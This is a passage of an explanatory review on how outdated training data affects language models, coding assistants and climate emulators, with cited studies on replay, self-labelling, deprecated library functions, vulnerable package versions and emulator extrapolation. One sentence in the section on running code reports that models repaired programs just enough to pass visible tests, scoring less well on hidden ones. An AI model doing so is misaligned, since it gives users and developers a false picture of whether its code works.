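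The results from Li and colleagues are consistent with this but do not prove that replay brings back false facts. The study measured how well models predict text, and replay could hurt predictions about PyTorch just by taking up training time. Web pages from before 2016 don't mention PyTorch, so they contain no false claims about it. Replay made much less difference on Wikipedia passages, changed or unchanged, than on general web text. Models often predicted a given month's version of Wikipedia best after training on web pages collected years later, perhaps because the web collections were slow to include the same Wikipedia text.

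An older experiment, *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022), measured changed and unchanged facts separately. It updated GPT-2, an early language model, with four successive monthly versions of Wikipedia. One copy trained on each full version, another only on the text that had changed, and a third on the changed text plus random parts of the original August 2021 version. After the first month, the copy trained only on changes predicted changed facts better than the copy trained on everything (284 against 360, where lower is better), with about a tenth of the training time. But it did worse on unchanged facts (409 against 379).

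Replaying the August text usually helped with unchanged facts. For changed facts, replay made the score worse in the second month (381 with replay and 337 without, where lower is better) but better in the fourth (323 and 365). So old text does not always hinder a model from learning new facts, even when some of that text is out of date. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, because few of its facts change within a few months. In a collection that spans ten years, more of the old text will be out of date.

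Developers could try to replay only what is still true. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to documents and filtering the old data, though they did not test either on their benchmark. Developers could also generate the replay data, which Zheng and colleagues tried in a separate test with 100 deliberately false facts. When Llama trained only on the edits, it gave the intended answer to 76 percent of new questions affected by them, but its accuracy on related questions that should not have changed fell from 54 to 10 percent. Adding generated questions about unchanged facts brought these figures to 77 and 52 percent. The generated questions protected the related facts without retraining the model on the replaced ones, but someone first had to know which facts had changed and which had not.

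### Old labels on new text

For some tasks, an old model can supply useful labels for new text without a document to correct it. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) studied four tasks: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging whether product reviews are positive, and sorting newspaper articles by subject. In each task, the correct label for a text does not depend on when the text is labeled.

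Agarwal and Nenkova found that training on recent examples labelled by people improved performance on all four tasks. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored 78.2 on newspaper articles from 2002 to 2004 when its training articles came from 1987 to 1989, and 86.6 when they came from 1999 to 2001. They then tried self-labelling, which means training a model on newer text labelled by an existing model. This improved performance consistently, and for finding names it worked better than training on new labels from people.

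An old model can label training data for a newer student because the text it labels is current. A model from 2014 has never seen the name of a politician who became known in 2018, but it can often recognise from the rest of the tweet that the word is a person's name. A student trained on many such tweets learns the new names and topics. The change in the tweets is covariate shift, so the old model's rule for choosing labels is still right.

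In concept drift, the same procedure would teach the student outdated answers. If the old model labels new tweets with the employer of each person they mention, it will give many people the employer they had in 2014. Spam carries a similar risk, since senders change their messages to get past filters, and an old filter may label the new kind as harmless. A student trained on such labels would also be familiar with the new inputs, which could make its mistakes harder to notice. People could check whether the old model's labels are still correct by labelling a small sample of recent examples, including some on which the model is confident.

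### Updating the weights or looking facts up

With retrieval, a developer can give a model current facts without changing its weights. When someone asks a question, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt, so the answer can cite a dated source. If the boundary of Ho Chi Minh City changes again, the developer only has to replace one document.

Retrieval depends on finding the right passage and on the model using it. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, several systems that searched a network of facts averaged only 17 percent accuracy and refused to answer 73 percent of questions. They often failed to find the relevant facts, and sometimes the model refused even when it had them. Jang and colleagues warn that outdated knowledge in the weights can conflict with a current passage and lead to a wrong answer. Öncel and colleagues cite Dai, Teehan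 and Ren (2025), who found that models' accuracy on questions from daily news declined over time even with retrieval.

Changing a model's weights avoids rereading the same long document for every question, and it seems to help small models connect new facts with one another. But the update starts to go out of date as soon as training ends, and the model easily loses small details. Zheng and colleagues got their best results by combining training with retrieval. When they gave the trained student ten retrieved facts with each question, it stopped making errors with exact numbers and overtook the prompt-only methods on single facts, while remaining ahead on harder questions.

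That comparison used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger current models may make better use of a passage in the prompt, just as six models in the Vietnamese test gave up-to-date answers every time the question included a date. Retrieval is probably the safer choice for facts that change often, such as prices or office-holders. Training makes more sense for background knowledge that lasts for years and that a model needs to understand what it retrieves. Retrieval also depends on the model recognising when it needs to search, and it may not search if generated training data have made it more confident in an old answer.

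## Coding assistants and superseded library versions

Outdated answers from models are easier to count in software than in most subjects, where few facts have an official date of change. Programs rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. A library's developers publish numbered versions with release dates and notes on what changed, so researchers can date the code that a model writes. They can also run the code against a particular version to see whether it still works.

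A function often goes out of date in two steps. PyTorch, the library for building neural networks, has long had this command for factorising a matrix A:

`torch.svd(A)`

Its developers now recommend this one instead:

`torch.linalg.svd(A)`

The old command is deprecated, as Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*. It still works, but PyTorch's developers advise against it and intend to remove it. Once they do, any program that calls it will stop with an error. SciPy, a scientific library, has already removed its `histogram` function, and its users have to switch to NumPy's. People notice a removed function as soon as they run the program, but they can go on using a deprecated one for years.

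### Which versions models choose

Programmers often list the exact version of each library a program needs so that others can install the same versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 Python questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. They asked for a version number beside every library but did not specify which version to use.

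The median version each model chose came out between 9 and 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff. Both extremes come from models whose developers publish no cutoff, so the researchers relied on the models' own answers, which are unreliable. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, the gap was about 16 months. Newer models did not necessarily choose newer versions. The median version was from July 2023 for Kimi K2.5, which gave its cutoff as April 2024, and from June 2023 for Qwen3.5, which gave its cutoff as January 2026.

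As with Bình Dương, the likely reason is that older text, here tutorials and installation files, dominates the training data. The models also made very similar choices. About 75 percent of the version numbers they gave for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although it has more than 50 published versions.

Old versions often have security flaws that later ones fix. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of the tasks involved at least one library version with a flaw listed in a public vulnerability catalogue. Between 72 and 91 percent of these flaws were public before the model's cutoff.

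These figures show how exposed a user might be, but they are an imperfect measure of how outdated the models are. The questions involved only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known flaws too. The most common vulnerable entry, version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, probably entered the data this way, since it came out after nearly all the models' cutoffs.

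The evidence from installation is clearer. Many older packages need a module called distutils, which Python's developers removed in version 3.12. On a second set of tasks, 91 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check of their function calls under Python 3.10, but only 34 percent did under Python 3.12. Switching to neighbouring library versions without changing the code fixed between 17 and 55 percent of the installation failures the researchers examined, so the choice of version was often the only obstacle.

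### Old function calls

Early studies found that models often used deprecated functions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured rates of 25 to 38 percent across eight Python libraries, including 37.4 percent for GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*GitChameleon 2.0*, a benchmark by Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can write code that works with a stated library version. Each of its 328 problems involves a documented change in one of 26 libraries, and hidden tests check the solution. The best models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48 to 51 percent. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, within the training period of most of the models, so the models had probably seen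 the right way to call the function, along with ways that were right for other versions. Similarly, in the Vietnamese test, models that had learned the new provinces still named the old ones.

Current models may well score higher on *GitChameleon 2.0*, but they still make this kind of mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write a program with LangChain, a fast-changing toolkit for building applications on language models. Three lines of the program tried to load components from their former locations in LangChain.

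They also examined 100 programs written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek, and found that 84 had import errors, which are mistakes in loading libraries. Only 17 of the 228 errors were clearly deprecated imports. Another 93 gave the wrong location for a component that does exist. Some of those locations may once have been correct, and the models may have invented others. The programs all used rapidly changing toolkits, so error rates would probably be lower for an older, more stable library.

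*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much working code relies on deprecated functions, which none of the figures above do. It used 82 problems that a program could solve with either a current function or a deprecated one that still ran, and scored the solutions in two ways. The lenient score accepts both kinds of function, and the strict score accepts only current ones.

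When Llama 3.1 8B wrote new code, its lenient score was 30.5 percent and its strict score 22.0 percent. When it adapted existing code to a different set of library versions, the scores were 64.6 and 42.7 percent. About 28 percent of the programs that passed their tests in the first task therefore used a deprecated function, as did about 34 percent in the second. The model is small, and the share would be lower in ordinary code, where many functions have no deprecated alternative. The gap between the two scores is many percentage points larger when the model starts from existing code, perhaps because that code already contains the old calls.

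### How old code could reach later models

Suppose a coding assistant writes `torch.svd` because the old function is common in its training data. The program works, so the programmer publishes it on GitHub. Someone else uses the same assistant to write practice problems for training another model, and some of the solutions also contain `torch.svd`. If a later model trains on both, its training data will contain more uses of the function than if people had written all the code. This is a form of repeated training on model output, except that people and computers check some of the output between rounds.

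Researchers have measured the first step in this loop, in which assistants write outdated code. Direct evidence also shows that generated code enters training data. NVIDIA's dataset of 15 million Python problems is one example, although nobody has reported how many of its solutions use deprecated functions.

Much less is known about the route through public repositories. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from GitHub's Copilot that the assistant contributes an average of 46 percent of all code on the site. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the assistant's code is public, how much is outdated, or how much programmers correct before publishing it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of ways to remove deprecated functions from a model's knowledge, notes that training collections may mix old and current usage, but it does not separate code written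 by people from code written by assistants.

The last link, in which assistants' old code makes later models more outdated, is an inference. The three Qwen models in the version study partly fit it. Two Qwen3 models with a stated cutoff of December 2024 typically chose versions from March and May 2023. Qwen3.5's stated cutoff was 13 months later, but the version it typically chose was only one to three months newer. However, a large stock of old human-written code would have the same effect. Isolating the loop would require training two models on the same repositories, with assistant-written code removed for one model, and comparing how often each uses deprecated functions.

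Programmers tend to fix or discard code that fails, so the loop probably carries relatively few calls to removed functions into public repositories. Calls to deprecated functions get through more easily because they still work. When the library's developers remove a deprecated function, all the copied calls to it stop working at once for anyone who upgrades.

Two other developments could strengthen it. One is that assistants seem to favour software that is already popular. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found a marked preference for Python across eight models. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues (2026), who argue that models tend to use widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. A popular library may be up to date, so this is not direct evidence of a preference for old software. But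 a new library starts with few examples, and if assistants rarely suggest it, people will publish fewer programs that use it.

Programmers also now write much less on Stack Overflow. According to Wang and colleagues, the site received more than 180,000 new questions a month in 2020 and at most about 18,000 a month in 2025. They attribute the decline partly to coding assistants, though they did not test this. Replies to questions about a new version often contain working solutions and details missing from the official manual. With fewer such questions, later models have less human-written material about recent versions to learn from. Manuals and release notes may fill part of the gap.

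### Supplying current documentation

An assistant can look up a library's current manual before it writes code. Ashik and colleagues tested how well this works with 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. They used 11 models whose training had ended before then, mostly small open ones, along with GPT-4o mini.

With only a short description of the change, 75 percent of the programs included some attempt to follow it, and 43 percent of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 93 and 66 percent. When the researchers also had the model reason first and then check its program against the documentation, about 74 percent of the programs that included an attempt ran. Nearly half of the remaining failures were unrelated to the change, so some of the shortfall comes from weak programming rather than outdated knowledge.

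The models struggled most with changes to an existing function's arguments, often calling the right function with its old arguments. They also struggled with new functions that had familiar names. Given the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini wrote a program using the older `unique`. Documentation in the prompt therefore does not always override what a model learned in training, at least for models of this generation.

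Documentation made only a small difference in the comparison with lenient and strict scores. The strict score for new code rose from 22.0 to 24.4 percent, or two more problems out of 82, and the lenient score fell by the same amount. For adapting existing code, both scores rose slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

The security of the versions that models choose depends heavily on the type of information they are given. Wang and colleagues told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and in a separate test gave them a list of specific versions to use. The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

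| Model | No guidance | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given a list of safer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 44 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 55 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 52 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56 | 55 | 22 |

The general instruction hardly helped, even though most of the flaws were public before the models' cutoffs. A model may be trained on text about a flaw and still fail to recall which versions have it. With the list, the models did not need to recall the versions. The figures still did not fall to zero, partly because about 9 percent of the libraries had no version without known flaws and partly because the models added libraries that were not on the list.

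### Running the code

If a program calls a function that no longer exists, running it produces an error message that usually names the function. The assistant can use this message to repair the program. Misra and colleagues let models revise solutions that had failed a test, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5 to 63.4 percent. Giving the model relevant documentation instead raised its score to 58.5 percent.

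Running a program is much less useful for finding deprecated functions. A program that calls `torch.svd` still factorises the matrix, so a test that checks only the result will pass. At most, the library prints a warning, which the test may ignore. Security flaws are even harder to find this way, because a vulnerable library normally works until someone attacks it. Wang and colleagues cite version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which installs without error but has seven known vulnerabilities. When the models chose their own library versions, GPT-5.4's programs passed their tests 49 percent of the time, while no other model exceeded 19 percent. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's answers to the Stack Overflow questions still included a vulnerable version.

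Developers who generate coding exercises could combine several checks before they train a model on the results:

| Check | Removed function | Deprecated function | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the program | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Run it with current libraries | Finds it if that line runs | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Run it and treat deprecation warnings as errors | Finds it if that line runs | Finds it if the library issues a warning | Misses it |
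| Look up its library versions in a vulnerability database | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the flaw is on record |

NVIDIA's check for valid Python belongs in the first row. It would accept a call to SciPy's removed `histogram` function because the line is still syntactically valid.

The software used for testing can also be out of date. Most of DeepSeek's programs passed a check of their function calls under Python 3.10 but not under Python 3.12, so a developer who tests only on the older version will approve code that fails for many users. A model can also repair a program just enough to pass the test it has seen. In experiments by Misra and colleagues, every model's score rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

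Better test results do not guarantee improvement in other respects. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later Claude and DeepSeek models on repairs to real software. The later models solved more problems, but on the problems both generations solved, automatic code analysis found no consistent improvement in quality.

Documentation and validation work well together. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that finds the relevant manual pages, writes the program, then tries to compile it and fix any errors. On 300 tasks with fast-changing toolkits, it reduced library-related errors by 38 to 55 percent across five models, including GPT-5, but roughly half the errors remained.

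### Editing the model

A developer can also try to change the model so that it writes the current function without help. Lin and colleagues tested ten ways of doing this on three small code models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They collected places in real code where the model wrote a deprecated function instead of the current one, then edited the model to write the current one there.

AdaLoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters, changed the models' calls most reliably. It also altered much unrelated code, so Lin and colleagues developed AdaLoRA-L, which confines the changes to layers that matter mainly for the target function. They compared both with a simple substitution program that does not change the model. When the model writes a deprecated function, the program replaces it with the current one from a list and has the model continue from there.

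The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first two columns show how often it wrote the current function, and the last shows how often it made the same call as before in code unrelated to the edit.

| Method | Code used for the edit (%) | Other code needing the same function (%) | Unrelated calls unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 99 |
| AdaLoRA | 98 | 71 | 49 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98 | 74 | 88 |
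| Substitution from a list | 98 | 97 | 99 |

Even the improved method changed 12 percent of unrelated calls, which is a lot for an edit meant to correct one function. The substitution program did better in the last two columns. Its weakness is that a new function may need different arguments, which changing the name does not supply. On the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole line correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for substitution, but AdaLoRA-L had trained on those lines. On other code that needed the same function, AdaLoRA-L was correct 21 percent of the time and substitution 23 percent.

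Substitution slows an assistant down, because it has to check each suggestion before showing it and sometimes regenerate part of it. Someone must also keep the list current. Updating it is probably easier than editing a model after every release, since developers usually name the replacement when they deprecate a function.

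## Climate emulators trained on past climates

Library developers announce what they change, so a list of replaced functions can stay current. People who plan dams need data about future decades, but they have no such announcements of how a river or the atmosphere will change.

Reservoir planners have long faced this problem. A reservoir has to hold enough water for a long drought, but 50 years of river measurements may include only two or three. Hydrologists therefore fit a statistical model to the measurements and use it to generate artificial river-flow records. In a simple version, each month's flow is the historical average for that month, plus a fixed share of the previous month's departure from its average, plus a random amount. A computer can produce a thousand years of flows this way, including many different droughts.

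The artificial years help planners compare reservoir sizes, but they contain no more information about the river than the 50 measured years do. They are also generated as if the river's averages and variability never change. If the average flow has since fallen by a tenth, the thousand-year record is too wet, and a reservoir that passes every test on it may still run dry. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had undermined this method's central assumption, and that planners should no longer by default treat past variability as a guide to the future.

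Climate scientists have another option, because they can use physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere behaves. Many now also train neural networks to predict that behavior faster, and most of those networks learn from data on past climates.

### Reanalysis, simulators and emulators

A climate simulator divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. It approximates processes smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds. Scientists can use the same program to simulate a climate that nobody has observed by raising the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2).

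A reanalysis uses a similar physical model to reconstruct past weather. The model forecasts a few hours ahead, a correction step moves the forecast towards measurements from stations, balloons and satellites, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. The result has a value for every grid cell, even where nobody took measurements, so it is partly recorded and partly synthetic. Some of its trends may come from the method. In ERA5, the reanalysis that most of these networks learn from, the lower tropical atmosphere became drier until the 1990s. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, note that other reanalyses disagree and that the drying may not be real.

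An emulator is a neural network that imitates a simulator or a reanalysis. A typical one takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses that prediction as the next input. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models run about 100 times faster than physical ones. The simulator or reanalysis is the generator and the emulator is the student, but researchers also use emulators as generators, for example to produce thousands of possible winters and count the rare extremes.

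The laws of physics will be the same in 2100 as in 1980, but the atmosphere will be warmer and moister. For an emulator that receives every relevant input, climate change is therefore covariate shift, and its training examples remain correct. The emulator can still fail, because it has learned a function that fits those examples, and nothing makes it follow the physics beyond them. The training goal doesn't help much either. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that developers optimise most emulators for accuracy over a few days, whereas a climate consists of statistics over years or decades.

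### Measuring the shift

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured how far the atmosphere has already moved. They took monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, moisture and the height of a pressure level from ERA5, and compared 1979–1988 with four later periods. Their main measure was the energy distance. If X and X′ are random draws from the earlier period and Y and Y′ are random draws from the later one, it is

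2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E means the average and the bars mean the distance between two draws. It compares the typical gap between periods with the typical gaps within them. Suppose the earlier period has two months, at 10 and 12 degrees. If the later period has the same two temperatures, the energy distance is 0. If the later months are at 11 and 13 degrees it is 1, and if they are at 14 and 16 degrees it is 6.

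To check whether a distance was due to chance, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues pooled the months of both periods, split them at random a thousand times, and counted how often a random split gave a distance at least as large. The evidence for a shift became stronger with each later period.

Nobody can test an emulator on observations from 2080, so one proposal is to use seasons as a stand-in for future climate change. Like climate change, the shift from winter to summer alters temperature and moisture but not the physics, and every existing dataset includes it. Climate scientists already use the seasonal cycle in a related way, to judge which simulators respond realistically to warming.

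Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested the idea with up to 200 small networks in each of four regions. Each network predicted monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and the height of the pressure level. They trained each design twice, first on the cooler season and then on 1979–1988, and tested it on the warmer season and on 2019–2025 respectively. In three of the four regions, designs that coped better with the change of season also coped better with the 40-year gap. They found that the link becomes unreliable where climate change has had too little effect to separate good designs from bad ones. The seasonal test therefore helps to choose between designs, but it doesn't predict how large an emulator's errors will be in a future climate.

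A second experiment trained more serious emulators, including the five best entries in a public competition, each on a single season, and tested them on the other three. These networks predict what clouds and radiation do inside each grid cell and are meant to run within a larger simulator. Their training data came from a ten-year simulation of a stable climate. Seven designs, four seasons, four regions and three repetitions gave 336 emulators.

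Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided each emulator's error by that of an emulator of the same design trained on the season being predicted, because some seasons are harder to predict than others. If a winter emulator has an error of 3 in summer and a summer emulator has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5. These ratios grew with the energy distance between the seasons in all four regions and for all seven designs. The relationship was moderate, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.57 across the regions, but for some cloud variables, emulators trained on autumn predicted summer better than the summer emulators did.

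Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training conditions. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because an emulator in real use trains on all four seasons. A warmer spring may resemble summers in its training data, but a summer hotter than any on record has no counterpart there.

They also compared the networks with a simple physical formula for radiation that had only 38 adjustable numbers. When fitted to summer data, the formula was the least accurate in summer but lost much less accuracy in other seasons than any network did. A set of small networks with separate members for clear and cloudy skies fell in between, more robust than the other networks and considerably more accurate than the formula.

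### Emulators that stop at 2014

Researchers can also use a physical simulator to generate an unseen future. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on simulations of 1850–2014 to predict temperature and precipitation from carbon dioxide, methane, soot and sulphur dioxide. They tested the networks on simulations of 2015–2023 and of two paths to 2100, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions.

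The table shows how much each network's error changed relative to its error on historical months held back from training. The figures are for EC-Earth3, one of the paper's two simulators.

| Network | Precipitation, 2015–2023 (%) | Precipitation, low emissions (%) | Precipitation, high emissions (%) | Temperature, high emissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | +2.3 | +4.2 | +7.2 | −3.9 |
| ConvLSTM | +1.9 | +3.8 | +6.7 | −4.6 |
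| ClimaX | +5.2 | +4.8 | +8.4 | +8.2 |

Precipitation errors rose in every case, and more with high emissions than with low. Temperature errors fell slightly for the two simpler networks. Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest this is because steady warming is easier to predict than the fluctuations of earlier decades. ClimaX, a larger network that had already been trained on many historical simulations, remained the most accurate throughout, although its accuracy fell the most.

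The 8 percent increase in error over a century of extreme emissions may be small because the networks were already inaccurate. Even on historical months, their errors ranged from about 0.8 to 1.1, whereas the best emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3. The networks had learned little about rainfall, so they had little accuracy to lose. The results are stronger evidence that accuracy falls more for rainfall than for temperature, and weaker evidence of how much accuracy a well-trained emulator would lose.

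Agana Navarro and colleagues excluded all simulations of the future from their training data. Many emulators have trained on such simulations, which makes it impossible to test how those emulators extrapolate. They call this contamination. The same simulations could still help when the goal is a useful emulator rather than a clean test, so they recommend training on varied future scenarios for that purpose.

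### Matching the record for the wrong reason

AIMIP is the largest comparison of emulators trained on observed climate (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026, *AIMIP Phase 1*). Six groups submitted eight emulators, whose learned parts were trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each emulator then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice throughout and predicting the weather over land and at higher altitudes.

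Baxter and colleagues examined how well the eight emulators reproduced the changes of 1981 to 2014, which were all in their training data. Land warmed by 0.96 degrees over that period in ERA5. Physical simulators mostly gave between 0.63 and 1.06 degrees of warming, while the emulators' results ranged from 0.28 degrees of cooling to 1.18 degrees of warming. The best emulators did as well as the physical simulators, but across several measures of temperature and humidity, the emulators disagreed with one another two to six times as much as the simulators did. For large-scale winds, the disagreement was about the same in both groups.

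Most of the emulators continued to warm at a similar rate after 2014, but NVIDIA's cBottle did not. Its land temperatures were almost exactly right on average during the training years, then fell back towards their earlier average in 2015–2024 and were 0.85 degrees too low.

The same emulator, cBottle, failed more clearly in the stratosphere. Above the equator, stratospheric winds switch from westward to eastward and back roughly every 28 months. This cycle arises within the atmosphere and does not follow sea surface temperatures. cBottle reproduced it almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014 (correlation 0.98) but not at all from 2015 to 2024 (correlation −0.1). cBottle uses the date and sea surface temperatures to generate each moment separately, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned which stratospheric winds went with each familiar pattern of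 sea temperatures. None of the other seven emulators produced a regular cycle.

An emulator can also get a trend right by linking it to the wrong cause. To see how, suppose that the warming of the land is

a·s + b·c,

where s is how much the sea has warmed and c is how much CO2 has risen, in units chosen so that the two have risen equally. Because s = c in every year of the record, the data determine only the sum a + b. If the sum is 0.9, an emulator with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 fits the record exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 0.9. Another thousand years in which s and c rose together would not help to choose between them.

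Baxter and colleagues ran this test on ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that takes CO2 as an input and is not one of the eight. They gave it the observed warming of the sea but held CO2 constant. In a similar test with physical simulators, the land still warmed by 0.60 degrees, compared with 0.90 when everything varied. In ACE2-ERA5, the land no longer warmed. The emulator had learned to link the land's warming to CO2, although in the physical simulators that warming comes mostly from the sea.

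Henn and colleagues left CO2 out of the AIMIP emulators' inputs for a related reason. CO2 has risen so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn, for instance, that a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) occurred at a particular concentration. But removing the input doesn't remove its effects from the training data. Most of the eight emulators show the stratosphere cooling, as it has in reality, even though they receive neither of the main causes, CO2 and ozone. They may have learned to predict the cooling from sea temperatures, which changed over the same years.

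The atmosphere above a given pattern of sea temperatures depends on the CO2 level. For an emulator that doesn't receive that level, the right output for the same input will be different in 2060 from what it was in 1990, which is concept drift even though the physics is constant. In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, Falasca (2026) studied the general problem of missing inputs in a small artificial system with practically unlimited training data. The network reproduced both the system's normal behaviour and its response to a disturbance when it received all the variables. When some were hidden, its success depended on which ones remained and on how well it represented the effect of the rest.

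Henn and colleagues also asked for runs in which the whole sea surface was 2 or 4 degrees warmer. The emulators' predictions diverged, but no observations exist to show which, if any, was right.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

A simulated past climate can provide a test with a known answer. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate. They then gave it the sunlight, winds and surface heating of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, and compared the emulator's ocean with the one produced for that period by the simulator that generated the training data.

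The Earth's orbit was slightly different in the mid-Holocene, which changed the strength and timing of the seasons. But in any region, at most 0.01 percent of mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7 percent in a simulation of strong warming. The mid-Holocene therefore tests whether an emulator can respond to a new pattern of familiar conditions, which should be easier than responding to a hotter world.

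The emulator got the patterns of fast changes largely right. Its change in the seasonal cycle of tropical Pacific surface temperatures had a correlation of 0.84 with the simulator's. Its change in the Pacific's seasonal range down to 500 metres had a correlation of 0.87 but was only about two thirds of the correct size. This underestimate appeared only when the emulator was run in the other climate, since emulators run in their own training climates had nearly the right seasonal range.

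The emulator did worse on slow changes. For the long-term shift in average temperature, the correlation was 0.37 in the top 200 metres and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. The simulator's deeper ocean had gradually cooled over much of the globe, and the emulator failed to reproduce this cooling. It had trained on sequences of at most eight months, in which a trend over centuries is almost invisible.

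Some of the emulator's success also came from its inputs. The winds and surface heating came from the finished mid-Holocene simulation, so they already reflected that climate's ocean. Subel and Zanna trained a second network that received only these surface conditions, not the ocean's current state. In the tropical Pacific, its pattern of long-term change was at least as accurate as the emulator's. The emulator did better on the size and depth of the changes and on the new seasonal cycle below the surface.

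They also found that the usual error measure is a poor guide to these abilities. Further training improved the emulator's average accuracy in the climate it was trained on, but did not reliably improve its response to the mid-Holocene, and that response got worse late in training.

### Simulating climates that have not occurred

If the historical record cannot separate the effects of two causes, researchers can separate them in a simulator by changing one cause and holding the other constant. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, illustrates the benefit. Several versions of ACE were trained on output from a physical simulator called SHiELD, and they differ mainly in which simulated climates their training data covered.

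ACE2-SHiELD was trained on simulations of the period since 1940. It reproduces that period well, including years held back from training. But when researchers uniformly warmed the sea in its input without changing CO2, it predicted that the land surface would cool.

*ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version of ACE2 trained on hypothetical climates. The training data came from SHiELD, coupled to a simplified ocean, and covered settled climates with one, two and four times the recent CO2 concentration. The emulator then reproduced the climate at three times the recent concentration, which was not in its training data. It predicted the patterns of change in temperature and rainfall at least as accurately as a coarser version of SHiELD did. It also performed reasonably well when CO2 rose gradually over 70 years.

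The emulator failed when CO2 quadrupled overnight. In reality the atmosphere would adjust over years as the ocean slowly warmed, but the emulator's atmosphere jumped almost at once to its final state, without conserving energy. Even in its training simulations, more CO2 had always come with a correspondingly warmer ocean, so the emulator could fit the data without learning the separate effects of CO2 and ocean warmth.

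Clark and colleagues therefore had SHiELD simulate combinations that would never occur naturally. In nine new five-year runs, the sea warmed by one degree a year. Every 30 days, the program set a new CO2 concentration of

2ⁿ × C,

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and C is one, two or four times the recent level. CO2 could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the recent concentration to 16 times as high, whatever the temperature of the sea. In the notation of the land-warming example, s and c no longer moved together, so the data could determine a and b separately.

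The new emulator trained on a mixture of these runs, the historical simulations, and the settled climates. It matched SHiELD in the situations its predecessors had handled well, and also when the sea was 4 degrees warmer and after a sudden quadrupling of CO2. It did so with about 25 percent fewer training examples than either predecessor, so the amount of data had not been the obstacle. Versions trained without the new runs could not separate the two effects.

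These 45 simulated years do not reproduce any past climate, so the premise that a generator reflects an earlier state of the world doesn't apply to them. But they cover only the causes that Clark and colleagues varied. The emulator has no input for soot or ozone, for example, and the ocean and sea ice are simplified or fixed in advance.

### Errors that come from the simulator

Success in these tests means that the emulator agrees with SHiELD. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) compared several ACE emulators with their training data and with ERA5 to find out which of the emulators' errors came from the training data.

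SHiELD simulates too many hot days. From 2001 to 2010, it had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many days as ERA5 on which the average land temperature exceeded thresholds between 25 and 35 degrees. ACE2-SHiELD had the same excess, while ACE2-ERA5, which has the same design but was trained on ERA5, had roughly the right number. Clark and colleagues' new emulator, which copes with sudden changes in CO2, matched SHiELD's count of hot days to within 1.4 percent in years it was not trained on, so it also reproduced the excess.

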